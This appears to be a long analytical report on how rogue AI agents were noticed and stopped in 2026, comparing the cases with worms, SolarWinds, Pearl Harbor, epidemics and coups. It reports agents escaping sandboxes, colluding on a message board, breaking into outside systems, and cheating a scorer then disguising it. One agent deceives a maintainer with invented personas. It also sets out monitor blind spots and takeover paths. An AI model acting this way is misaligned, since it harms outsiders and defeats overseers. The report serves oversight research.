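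Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the activity came from a single persistent Mythos 5 agent, so these proportions are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It studied the volunteers who maintained the project, then used several invented people to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. A reviewer can see that code is bad without knowing who wrote it or why. Kapoor and Narayanan hope for this kind of resilience, and here it worked against an AI system that was lying to people on its own initiative.

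The maintainer could reject the code but could not switch off the agent, so stopping it depended on AISI noticing the problem. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. They stopped every run of the exercise and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

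AISI's staff had some advantages over OpenAI's. They had 122 runs to look through, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and they could stop the exercise with little loss. They also found deception of a real volunteer, which nobody could mistake for normal test behaviour because no hacking exercise on a simulated network calls for it. But OpenAI's responders could also have ended a run within minutes on 27 June. AISI moved faster mainly because its staff recognised the emergency at once.

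Slow detection was the weak point, as up to three days passed before the alert. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Its general security monitoring caught the agent because the agent sent data in a conspicuous way. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

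AISI also found a small version of OpenAI's message board. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts and files the first agent had left behind. The agents at OpenAI were OpenAI models, while most of the activity at AISI came from an Anthropic model, so looking for other agents is not limited to one company's models.

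AISI's evidence is mixed on when the agents realised they were acting in the real world, and some may have believed it was all a fictional test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to think they could not solve the exercise without going beyond it, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

### Break-ins that Anthropic found in old records

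Anthropic's incidents came to light because OpenAI's did. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement. A Claude model had got into an organisation's production database in one case, published a malicious software package in another, and scanned about 9,000 targets in a third. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) adds that the package ran on 15 real systems.

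Anthropic regards this as a failure of containment rather than an escape. Its testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, leaving it connected to the real internet. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break through a barrier.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the company's first review missed. Staff found it in August, about seven months later, while collecting records to share with METR. Their AI-assisted search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the incident was among them.

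Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is some reassurance that Anthropic's records don't contain dozens more, provided that Claude is a good judge of its own behaviour. The search also gives an idea of how much material people now have to sort through.

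A month later, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported another disclosure about agents being tested.

### Who noticed, and how

| Incident | Who noticed | Sign | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents use a forbidden message board | An internal team, later security staff | Notes and internet use, later odd use of credentials | 2 weeks to notice; 68 days to start stopping the runs |
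| Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team | Several anomalies that AI monitoring linked together | 4½ days to cut the agents off |
| Agents under test at AISI target outsiders | AISI's security team | Data leaving through Tor | Up to 3 days to notice; under 1 hour to stop the runs |
| Claude enters outside systems during tests | Anthropic's staff, searching old records | Internet access in transcripts | Up to about 7 months |

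The times run from the first known act in each case, which for OpenAI is the note of 12 May. The times are not strictly comparable, because asking another agent for a file is much less serious than breaking into a company.

Ordinary computer security tools raised the alarms that stopped agents at OpenAI, Hugging Face and AISI. The tools monitored network traffic and credential use, as they would for a human intruder, and detection did not depend on working out what an agent intended. That is encouraging because thousands of organisations already have such tools. But these agents were scanning networks, overloading servers and failing at most of what they tried. An agent that used a valid password at a normal rate during office hours would produce much less unusual activity for the same tools to detect.

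OpenAI and AISI found their incidents, and Anthropic its first three, within about ten days in late July. Anthropic's January case turned up in August. These discoveries came close together partly because people had started to look. Other organisations that run agents may have similar cases in records that nobody has searched.

### How close was it to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the OpenAI incident for METR, has called it more than halfway to a takeover. OpenAI describes it as the first known unauthorised attack by a group of autonomous agents.

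A good deal of evidence supports Cotra's view. The agents escaped their sandboxes, found one another and divided up the work. One early agent that was running short of time wrote up its findings and handed them to a newer agent with a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. The group's progress also outlasted the agents that made it. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

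METR also found agents that deliberately ruined their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the result, which rival copies would have had no reason to do. Many of these agents believed they had already failed, so they often had little to lose. Still, METR saw no sign of agents freeloading on the others' work.

The agents were poorly coordinated. They overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Even so, they got deep into a professional company's systems in a weekend.

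People who are less alarmed stress that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because the test was meant to measure how well they could hack. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the dangerous actions, and agents were sometimes more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and software that customers' agents get. If a hundredfold drop had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and there might never have been a busy message board to recruit them. But a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in, so seven could have been enough to start the attack.

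The test conditions may not have been a special case, either. AI companies keep their newest and strongest models in-house, often with fewer safeguards than their products have, and a takeover attempt could begin there.

A second objection is that the agents were pursuing test scores, not power. METR's findings broadly support this, but agents can gather a lot of power without valuing it for its own sake. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, but 66 also showed a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials. An AI model assigned these labels and METR did not have time to check them closely, but OpenAI also saw agents lose sight of their own tasks and start collecting whatever access might be useful to the group.

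Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They thought the scorer would check how they had found their answers, so they kept working for days to disguise the cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on 9 July and received full marks.

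The strongest reason to doubt that the agents were close to a takeover is that they never multiplied on their own. The board grew from 76 contributors six hours after the first message to a total of about 1,200 by 13 July, which is about four doublings in under five days. But the new contributors were all agents that OpenAI had launched for its own tests, and the group could recruit from nowhere else. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers to run their models, so an ordinary shutdown could always have stopped them from gaining scale. Most of the attack ended when the runs did on 12 July.

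Whether this amounts to more than half of a takeover depends partly on how much weight each step gets. The agents had taken most of the steps if all count equally. But they may have made only a small part of the progress needed if the missing steps, getting an independent supply of computing power and a lasting common aim, are much harder than everything before them. Experiments in which models copied themselves from server to server suggest that independent computing power is becoming easier to get, at least where machines are poorly defended. The incident offers little evidence about how hard it is for agents to form a lasting common aim.

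Commentators disagreed about this as soon as the news broke. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics used to say AI would be dangerous only if somebody could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then got by ordinary means. Future agents could likewise gain whatever the agents lacked in July, so its absence then isn't very reassuring, though the precedent doesn't show that they will gain it.

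The events of 19 July give some support to both sides. That afternoon, agents had administrator access to a server cluster that ran OpenAI's test machines, and they had read hundreds of the company's passwords and keys. Responders had known for more than five hours that something was wrong. The agents solved their assigned hacking exercise at 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

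## How much of AI systems' work people still see

In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies learned mainly from old records what their own agents had been doing. METR had already studied how far such agents might get before anyone noticed. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using for their own work between 16 February and 16 March, about four months before the attack on Hugging Face.

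### METR's report on four companies

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

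METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, with means being the harmful actions that agents were able to take. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

METR looked at whether agents might have a motive to attempt something harmful. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power. But agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. This goal can be motive enough for a rogue deployment, because extra computing power helps with almost any task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes an agent told to use a particular older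 model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. The agent recognised the requirement but also noticed that the scorer checked only the answers. It used a free AI model it found online instead.

AI systems' opportunity to do harm depended on the companies' safeguards. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

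METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is good evidence that the companies could have stopped their agents. It is weaker evidence that they would have noticed signs of a rogue deployment, because a company investigates only if somebody suspects something. METR also expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

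METR acknowledges that the report has limits. Any company could have left the project partway without METR telling the public. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell which had the weakest monitoring. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. However, no company had the right to approve the final report, though some had that right in METR's earlier projects.

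METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By 5 December it had not published a second report, and the assessments featured on its home page were narrower. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for this assessment but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

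Outsiders may soon see more of AI systems' work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that all leading developers host such teams continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reporting would have produced two more reports since METR's assessment ended in March.

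### Who does the work

People now have far more AI work to check. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). This figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do or whether a person read it before it went into use, so engineers could, in principle, have checked every line.

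The filing also makes that hard to believe, because the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. To take invented numbers, suppose an engineer used to contribute 100 lines a day and a colleague could carefully read 300 lines an hour. Checking a day's work would have taken 20 minutes, but with 45 times as much code it would take 15 hours. The colleague would have to skim, check only the riskiest parts or hand the reading to an AI model. Some of the extra code may be for experiments that nobody needs to check closely, but a harmful agent could use an experiment too.

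Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI divided the work in each category, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated the work was. The estimate therefore depends partly on Claude's judgement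 of its own role.

People could still see much of the work that Claude led, but they were more likely to see the result than the steps. For example, an engineer might ask for a faster program to load training data and receive one that passes every test. If the agent had opened a new cloud account to test the program and left the account active, the finished program would contain no trace of the account.

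OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now use coding agents all day, often in several sessions at once. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They make these decisions mostly before and after the agents' work, so making them shows people little of what the agents do in between.

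### What a 27-hour time horizon means for a reviewer

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed measuring AI models by the length of tasks they can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50 per cent. In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes.

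Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that rate continued, the horizon after *m* months would be

27 hours × 2^(m/3.6)

After a year this comes to about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. If internal models improved at the same rate, their horizons have grown about fivefold since METR finished assessing the four companies in March.

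METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can act alone for 27 hours. METR also notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This speed makes their work harder to review. Suppose an agent takes six hours to finish a task that would take a person 27 hours, and a careful reviewer needs a quarter of that 27 hours, or nearly seven hours, to check it. The reviewer then falls behind a single agent, and many researchers run several. The agent also fails about half the time on tasks of this length. In METR's tests a program can usually find the failures, but in ordinary work somebody has to look for them.

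METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In a November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI looked at tasks its researchers gave to agents. Without human help, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

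Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent reliability, the time horizon people extrapolate from METR's chart is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work. A reanalysis of METR's data gives some support to both sides. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however the analysis was done, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

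Agents' failures on real work help human oversight, because a researcher who steps in when an agent gets stuck has a chance to notice something odd. Agents needed help with or failed at about 77 per cent of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 54 per cent in October. As agents improve, people will have fewer reasons to look at their work unless companies deliberately create new ones.

### Mistakes that expose agents or limit their plans

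Some mistakes make a harmful agent easier to catch. According to 80,000 Hours, METR found that agents encoded suspicious commands in ways that made them more conspicuous, gave incoherent justifications, and checked on their own sabotage in ways that drew the monitors' attention. A person who knew how to hide would probably have avoided these mistakes.

Other mistakes leave an agent hidden but make its plans fail. In one METR test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four attempts. Rogue copies this bad at business would soon run out of money if they had to rent computers, though they could avoid this by stealing computing power.

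Newer models still have such weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings. An agent with these habits might well commit to a bad takeover plan and fail to notice that it wasn't working.

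METR found similar problems when it asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are improving at such tasks too. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar", and it now rates some, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

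The unevenness may arise because agents do best when they can make many small attempts and quickly learn whether each one worked. Breaking into a server often allows this, since an attacker can usually try another password after one fails. Hiding from investigators is different because one failure can end the attempt. This suggests that people are better protected against a long, secret takeover than against a fast, noisy break-in. In the July attack, for example, the agents were poor strategists but still got deep into Hugging Face's systems.

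### AI monitors

People cannot read everything that agents do, but other AI models can. These models read quickly and run at weekends, and a company can add more of them as it adds agents. A monitor that checks an action before it takes effect can also cut the response delay to almost nothing, at least for actions it recognises as dangerous.

In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and a live monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or roughly 700 a day. A second system reviews the agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. These figures don't measure how many dangerous actions the monitors miss.

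Even a fairly weak monitor can be useful against a long plan. If a plan needs 20 harmful steps and the monitor has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But if the monitor has a blind spot that covers all 20 steps, it will miss the whole plan. An early alert also helps only if it leads somebody to stop the agent.

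Monitors work best when they can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. METR found in early 2026 that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Their design prevented them from carrying out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. Their developers also said they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible, which made it more likely to reflect what the models were really doing. But in December the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

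Companies mostly monitor their models with their own models. If an agent is untrustworthy, a monitor built on the same model may be too. As a partial solution, 80,000 Hours describes mixing staged examples of misconduct into the monitor's work to see whether it reports them. This helps only if the monitor cannot tell staged cases from real ones. Even a loyal monitor could be too lenient, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Using a model from another company would reduce both problems, but companies are reluctant to show a competitor their internal work.

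People also rely on AI to choose what they review. Of the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's system flags each week, only the 50 or so highest-priority ones go to a human. At ten minutes each, one person could read those in a little over a day, while reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 people working full time. Ranking is a sensible way to handle so many false alarms, but a real takeover attempt ranked hundredth would probably not reach a person. Anthropic could partly check the ranking by having staff read a random sample of lower-ranked transcripts. A sample of 50 would almost certainly miss a single hidden attempt, but it would reveal any serious kind of misconduct that the system regularly ranked too low.

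## How past attacks, outbreaks and coups were noticed and stopped

People have watched AI agents for only a few years but have much longer experience of computer worms, spies, epidemics and coups. Researchers have studied some of these closely enough to say when the first sign appeared, how long the response took and why it worked or failed. None of these threats was an AI system, so the comparisons need adjusting for AI's speed, the number of copies and its dependence on computers that people run.

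### A worm that outran everyone

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm later called Slammer began to spread among computers running Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues calculated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. It carried no destructive instructions, but its heavy traffic put cash machines out of service and caused airlines to cancel flights.

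Slammer spread fast because it fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, and an infected machine could send thousands of these every second to random addresses without waiting for a reply. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. It infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001, but the number of infected machines doubled only every 37 minutes.

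Within an hour, many network operators were discarding all traffic to the port, or numbered channel, that Slammer used. This relieved the congestion but saved almost no machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all those it could. An hour is about 420 times as long as Slammer took to double. Code Red would only have tripled in an hour, so the same response could have protected most of its potential victims.

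Slammer was also unusually easy to block. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that the worm's packets were easy to recognise and that little else of importance used the same port. If it had travelled as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did. A more sophisticated worm might have stopped transmitting after ten minutes. People would then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. The paper concludes that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

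AI agents that had to copy a whole model could not spread nearly as fast as the Slammer worm, because a capable model takes up billions of bytes. The self-copying agents that Air and colleagues tested were closer to Code Red's pace. A response within an hour could still stop most of the spread of agents that slow. The harder problem would be deciding what to block, because agents would probably use web traffic and cloud services that businesses also need. Unlike Slammer, they could also look for another route once people had closed the first.

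The best protection against the Slammer worm was a patch that Microsoft had released about six months earlier. Patched machines were safe however fast the worm spread, and their owners didn't need to notice the attack. Defenders can no longer count on that much time. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by the security firm Mandiant, estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch is released (Kutscher, 2026).

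### The second phone

Slammer generated so much network traffic that everybody noticed it, but the hackers who broke into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, took great care to avoid attention. The US government says they worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, dates the start of their campaign to September 2019. The GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) says they may have got in as early as January 2019.

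SolarWinds made Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their own networks. In the spring of 2020, the company unknowingly sent out Orion updates containing a back door, and nearly 18,000 customers received one. The hidden code could wait up to two weeks before doing anything. It then disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic, according to NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*.

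Several organisations noticed something odd involving SolarWinds' Orion software. In late May 2020, the US Justice Department noticed that a server running a trial copy of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar machine. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a *Wired* report that the department asked Mandiant for help and also involved Microsoft. SolarWinds' engineers searched their code for a flaw and found none. The investigation wound down in July, and a month later the department bought Orion.

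Also in July, the security firm Volexity traced suspicious activity on a client's computers to what it thought might be a bad Orion update. It cleaned up the client's network but didn't alert SolarWinds or the government, because it thought its evidence was too weak. In the autumn another firm, Palo Alto Networks, found a back door that seemed to come from Orion. The two companies, Palo Alto Networks and SolarWinds, investigated but could not find the cause and closed the case.

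FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the intruder in November. Someone on its security team noticed that an employee seemed to have two phones registered on the network and called to ask about it. The employee had not registered the second one. FireEye's investigators traced the intrusion to Orion, and on 13 December the government ordered its agencies to protect themselves.

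The hackers had been inside customers' networks for about nine months. The Justice Department noticed something within the first two or three, so most of the delay came from failing to identify the cause, as it did at OpenAI in 2026. Each investigator had one suspicious server or one puzzling client. If they had shared their findings, they would have seen unrelated organisations having trouble with the same program. GAO found that even after the discovery, sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult.

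The hackers went on to exploit only about 100 companies and a dozen government agencies. Human intruders have to choose which networks to explore, because each one takes skilled work. A large group of AI agents could explore many more at once, but each extra network would give somebody else a chance to notice. If the chance of discovery were 1 per cent in each network, independently, intruders would have a 33 per cent chance of staying hidden in all 110 networks, and almost no chance if they were in 1,000.

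AI agents would also have more to lose from discovery than human hackers. If the owners had shut down the servers that the Russian hackers rented in the United States, the hackers would still have been safe elsewhere. AI agents might be running on the servers they rent, so closing their accounts could remove the agents along with their tools.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Many intruders stay hidden for weeks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days between break-in and detection for the cases it investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and are perhaps the closest human equivalent to AI copies doing paid work under invented names. Intruders using a back door called BRICKSTORM stayed for 393 days on average. Many companies delete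 their logs after 90 days, so by the time they found these intruders, they could no longer see how the break-in had started.

Copies that doubled weekly would multiply fourfold in 14 days and about 175,000-fold in 122 days, unless they ran short of machines or money first. An AI takeover attempt as well hidden as a typical spy could therefore reach scale before anyone noticed, even if it grew fairly slowly.

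The 14-day median probably overstates how quickly defenders detect break-ins, because some attackers want their victims to know. In 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and 44 per cent of those involving ransomware, the victim first heard about the break-in from the attacker. AI agents quietly gathering resources would have no reason to reveal themselves. But a company that catches an intruder within minutes may never need to call Mandiant, so the figures also leave out many of the fastest detections. Victims are getting better at noticing break-ins themselves, and found the first evidence in 52 per cent of cases in 2025, up from 43 per cent in 2024.

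### Why people misread good evidence

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of failures like the Justice Department's, in which officials have a sign and misunderstand it. Before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In one, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour. On 27 November, Washington warned its Pacific commanders that war might be close.

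Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that point to the real danger, from noise, the clues that point elsewhere. Signals are easy to pick out afterwards. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, they were mixed in with many reports about other possible targets, some of them correct, since Japan also attacked Malaya and the Philippines. Secrecy made the problem worse because few officials could read the decoded messages, and the commanders in Hawaii were not among them.

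Defenders' expectations affected how they prepared for attacks and how they read warnings. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the army commander in Hawaii was worried about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb. At 7.02 on the morning of the attack, two soldiers at a radar station detected a large group of planes. The officer they telephoned knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. The attack began less than an hour later. OpenAI's responders also had a plausible harmless explanation for their alert on 27 June 2026, because it came from a test in which agents were supposed to be hacking.

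Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argued that governments can reduce intelligence failures but never eliminate them. In his view, the worst mistakes are usually made by leaders who receive a warning and don't believe it, or who wait for certainty, and seldom by the people who collect information. Governments could issue warnings on weaker evidence, but that produces more false alarms, and leaders learn to ignore warnings. Israel called up some of its reserves in May 1973 when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and no attack came. When Egypt prepared again in October, Israel ordered full mobilisation only on the morning of the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

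Betts concluded that countries need to be able to survive a surprise. The United States survived Pearl Harbor and won the war, but that advice is much less useful against an AI takeover, where the losers might not be able to recover. Officers in 1941 also knew what an air raid on a harbour looked like, because British planes had attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto a year earlier. Nobody has seen an AI takeover attempt, so people have less idea which signals to look for. But an AI company can read nearly everything its own agents write, as long as they stay on its computers, which is an advantage the codebreakers didn't have.

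### SARS and Covid-19

Two outbreaks of related viruses, 17 years apart, show that stopping an outbreak depends heavily on when signs appear. The first known case of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) occurred in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials concealed the extent of the outbreak, and the World Health Organization (WHO) did not issue a global alert until 12 March 2003, about four months after the first known case. Health workers still stopped the disease, and the WHO declared it contained on 5 July. By then, SARS had infected about 8,000 people and killed 774.

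Covid-19 spread to almost every country even though it was noticed within about a month of the first known cases. The WHO learned of an unexplained cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence by 11 January 2020.

Much of the difference lies in how the two diseases spread. Suppose each infected person passes a disease to *R* others, and a share *θ* of those infections happens before the person has symptoms. If health workers isolated every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appeared, the number of new infections per patient would fall to

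*R* × *θ*

and the outbreak would shrink only if this were less than 1. Christophe Fraser and colleagues used this reasoning in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004). They estimated that *θ* for SARS was below 11 per cent. If *R* is 3, isolation leaves at most 0.33 new infections per patient, and the disease dies out. For Covid-19, Xi He and colleagues estimated in April 2020 that about 44 per cent of transmission happened before symptoms. With the same *R*, that leaves 1.3, so the outbreak keeps growing even if health workers isolate every visibly sick person at once.

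The equivalent for AI agents is copying themselves before they do anything alarming. An agent that damaged a customer's files before copying itself would be like SARS, because people could find it by the damage and remove it before it had made many copies. The forty stray copies on the abandoned cloud account are more like Covid-19. A company that searches only for harmful acts would find such copies only after they had spread, so it also needs to watch for copying.

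Governments were willing to take drastic action in both outbreaks, but most waited too long against Covid-19. In April 2003, China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing over their handling of SARS, and several cities put thousands of people into quarantine. The WHO declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, but an independent panel later found that many countries spent February waiting to see what would happen. If cases double every three days, they multiply about a thousandfold in 30 days. By April, governments had told billions of people to stay at home, at enormous economic cost. Most had acted only after seeing hospitals fill up, when less drastic measures no longer worked.

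Some places were willing and able to act in time. New Zealand closed its borders, imposed a strict lockdown and had no known active cases by June 2020. But it could not end the pandemic elsewhere, so it had to keep its borders closed or let the virus back in. A country that shut down every rogue AI agent on its territory would have the same problem, and closing its borders would help less because agents can enter through any internet connection.

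Experience also helped Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS and began checking passengers from Wuhan on the day the WHO first heard of the cluster of cases there. This supports the argument that people adapt after a warning. The agent break-ins of summer 2026 might prepare AI companies in the same way, although those agents were clumsy and the lessons may not help against more careful ones.

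Unlike a virus, an AI system depends on powered computers that people own and maintain. But it could also study the response and lie to the people running it, which no virus can do. Humanity survived Covid-19 easily, as RAND's argument about human resilience would predict, but did not stop the virus. It did stop SARS, but within a year researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing had caught the virus in laboratories that kept samples of it. A forgotten copy of a dangerous model could similarly restart a takeover attempt that people had stopped.

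### When a small group seizes power

A coup is the closest human parallel to a takeover by a small, coordinated group. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove a country's leader. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days. By 2023 the updated total was 491 attempts, of which 245 (49.9 per cent) succeeded. These totals may change, because Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced substantial revisions.

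Small groups of plotters win half the time against governments that usually command far more soldiers. That is alarming, but plotters may face prison or death if they fail, so most of them probably act only when they expect to win. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how an average group of plotters would do, and it can't be applied to AI systems. It does give some support to the worry about patient AI systems, which would also wait for good odds.

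The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never led to open action, because these are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes them, and recorded 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54 per cent of the cases where they acted, but 41 per cent of all recorded cases. About a quarter of the known plots never led to an open attempt.

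Coups often fail because the plotters cannot win over the rest of the army. They must keep their group small to protect the secret, then suddenly need thousands of people to obey them. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) argues that most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, for example by taking over a broadcasting station. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup that failed because he lacked support across the military. The 1991 Soviet coup removed President Gorbachev for only three days.

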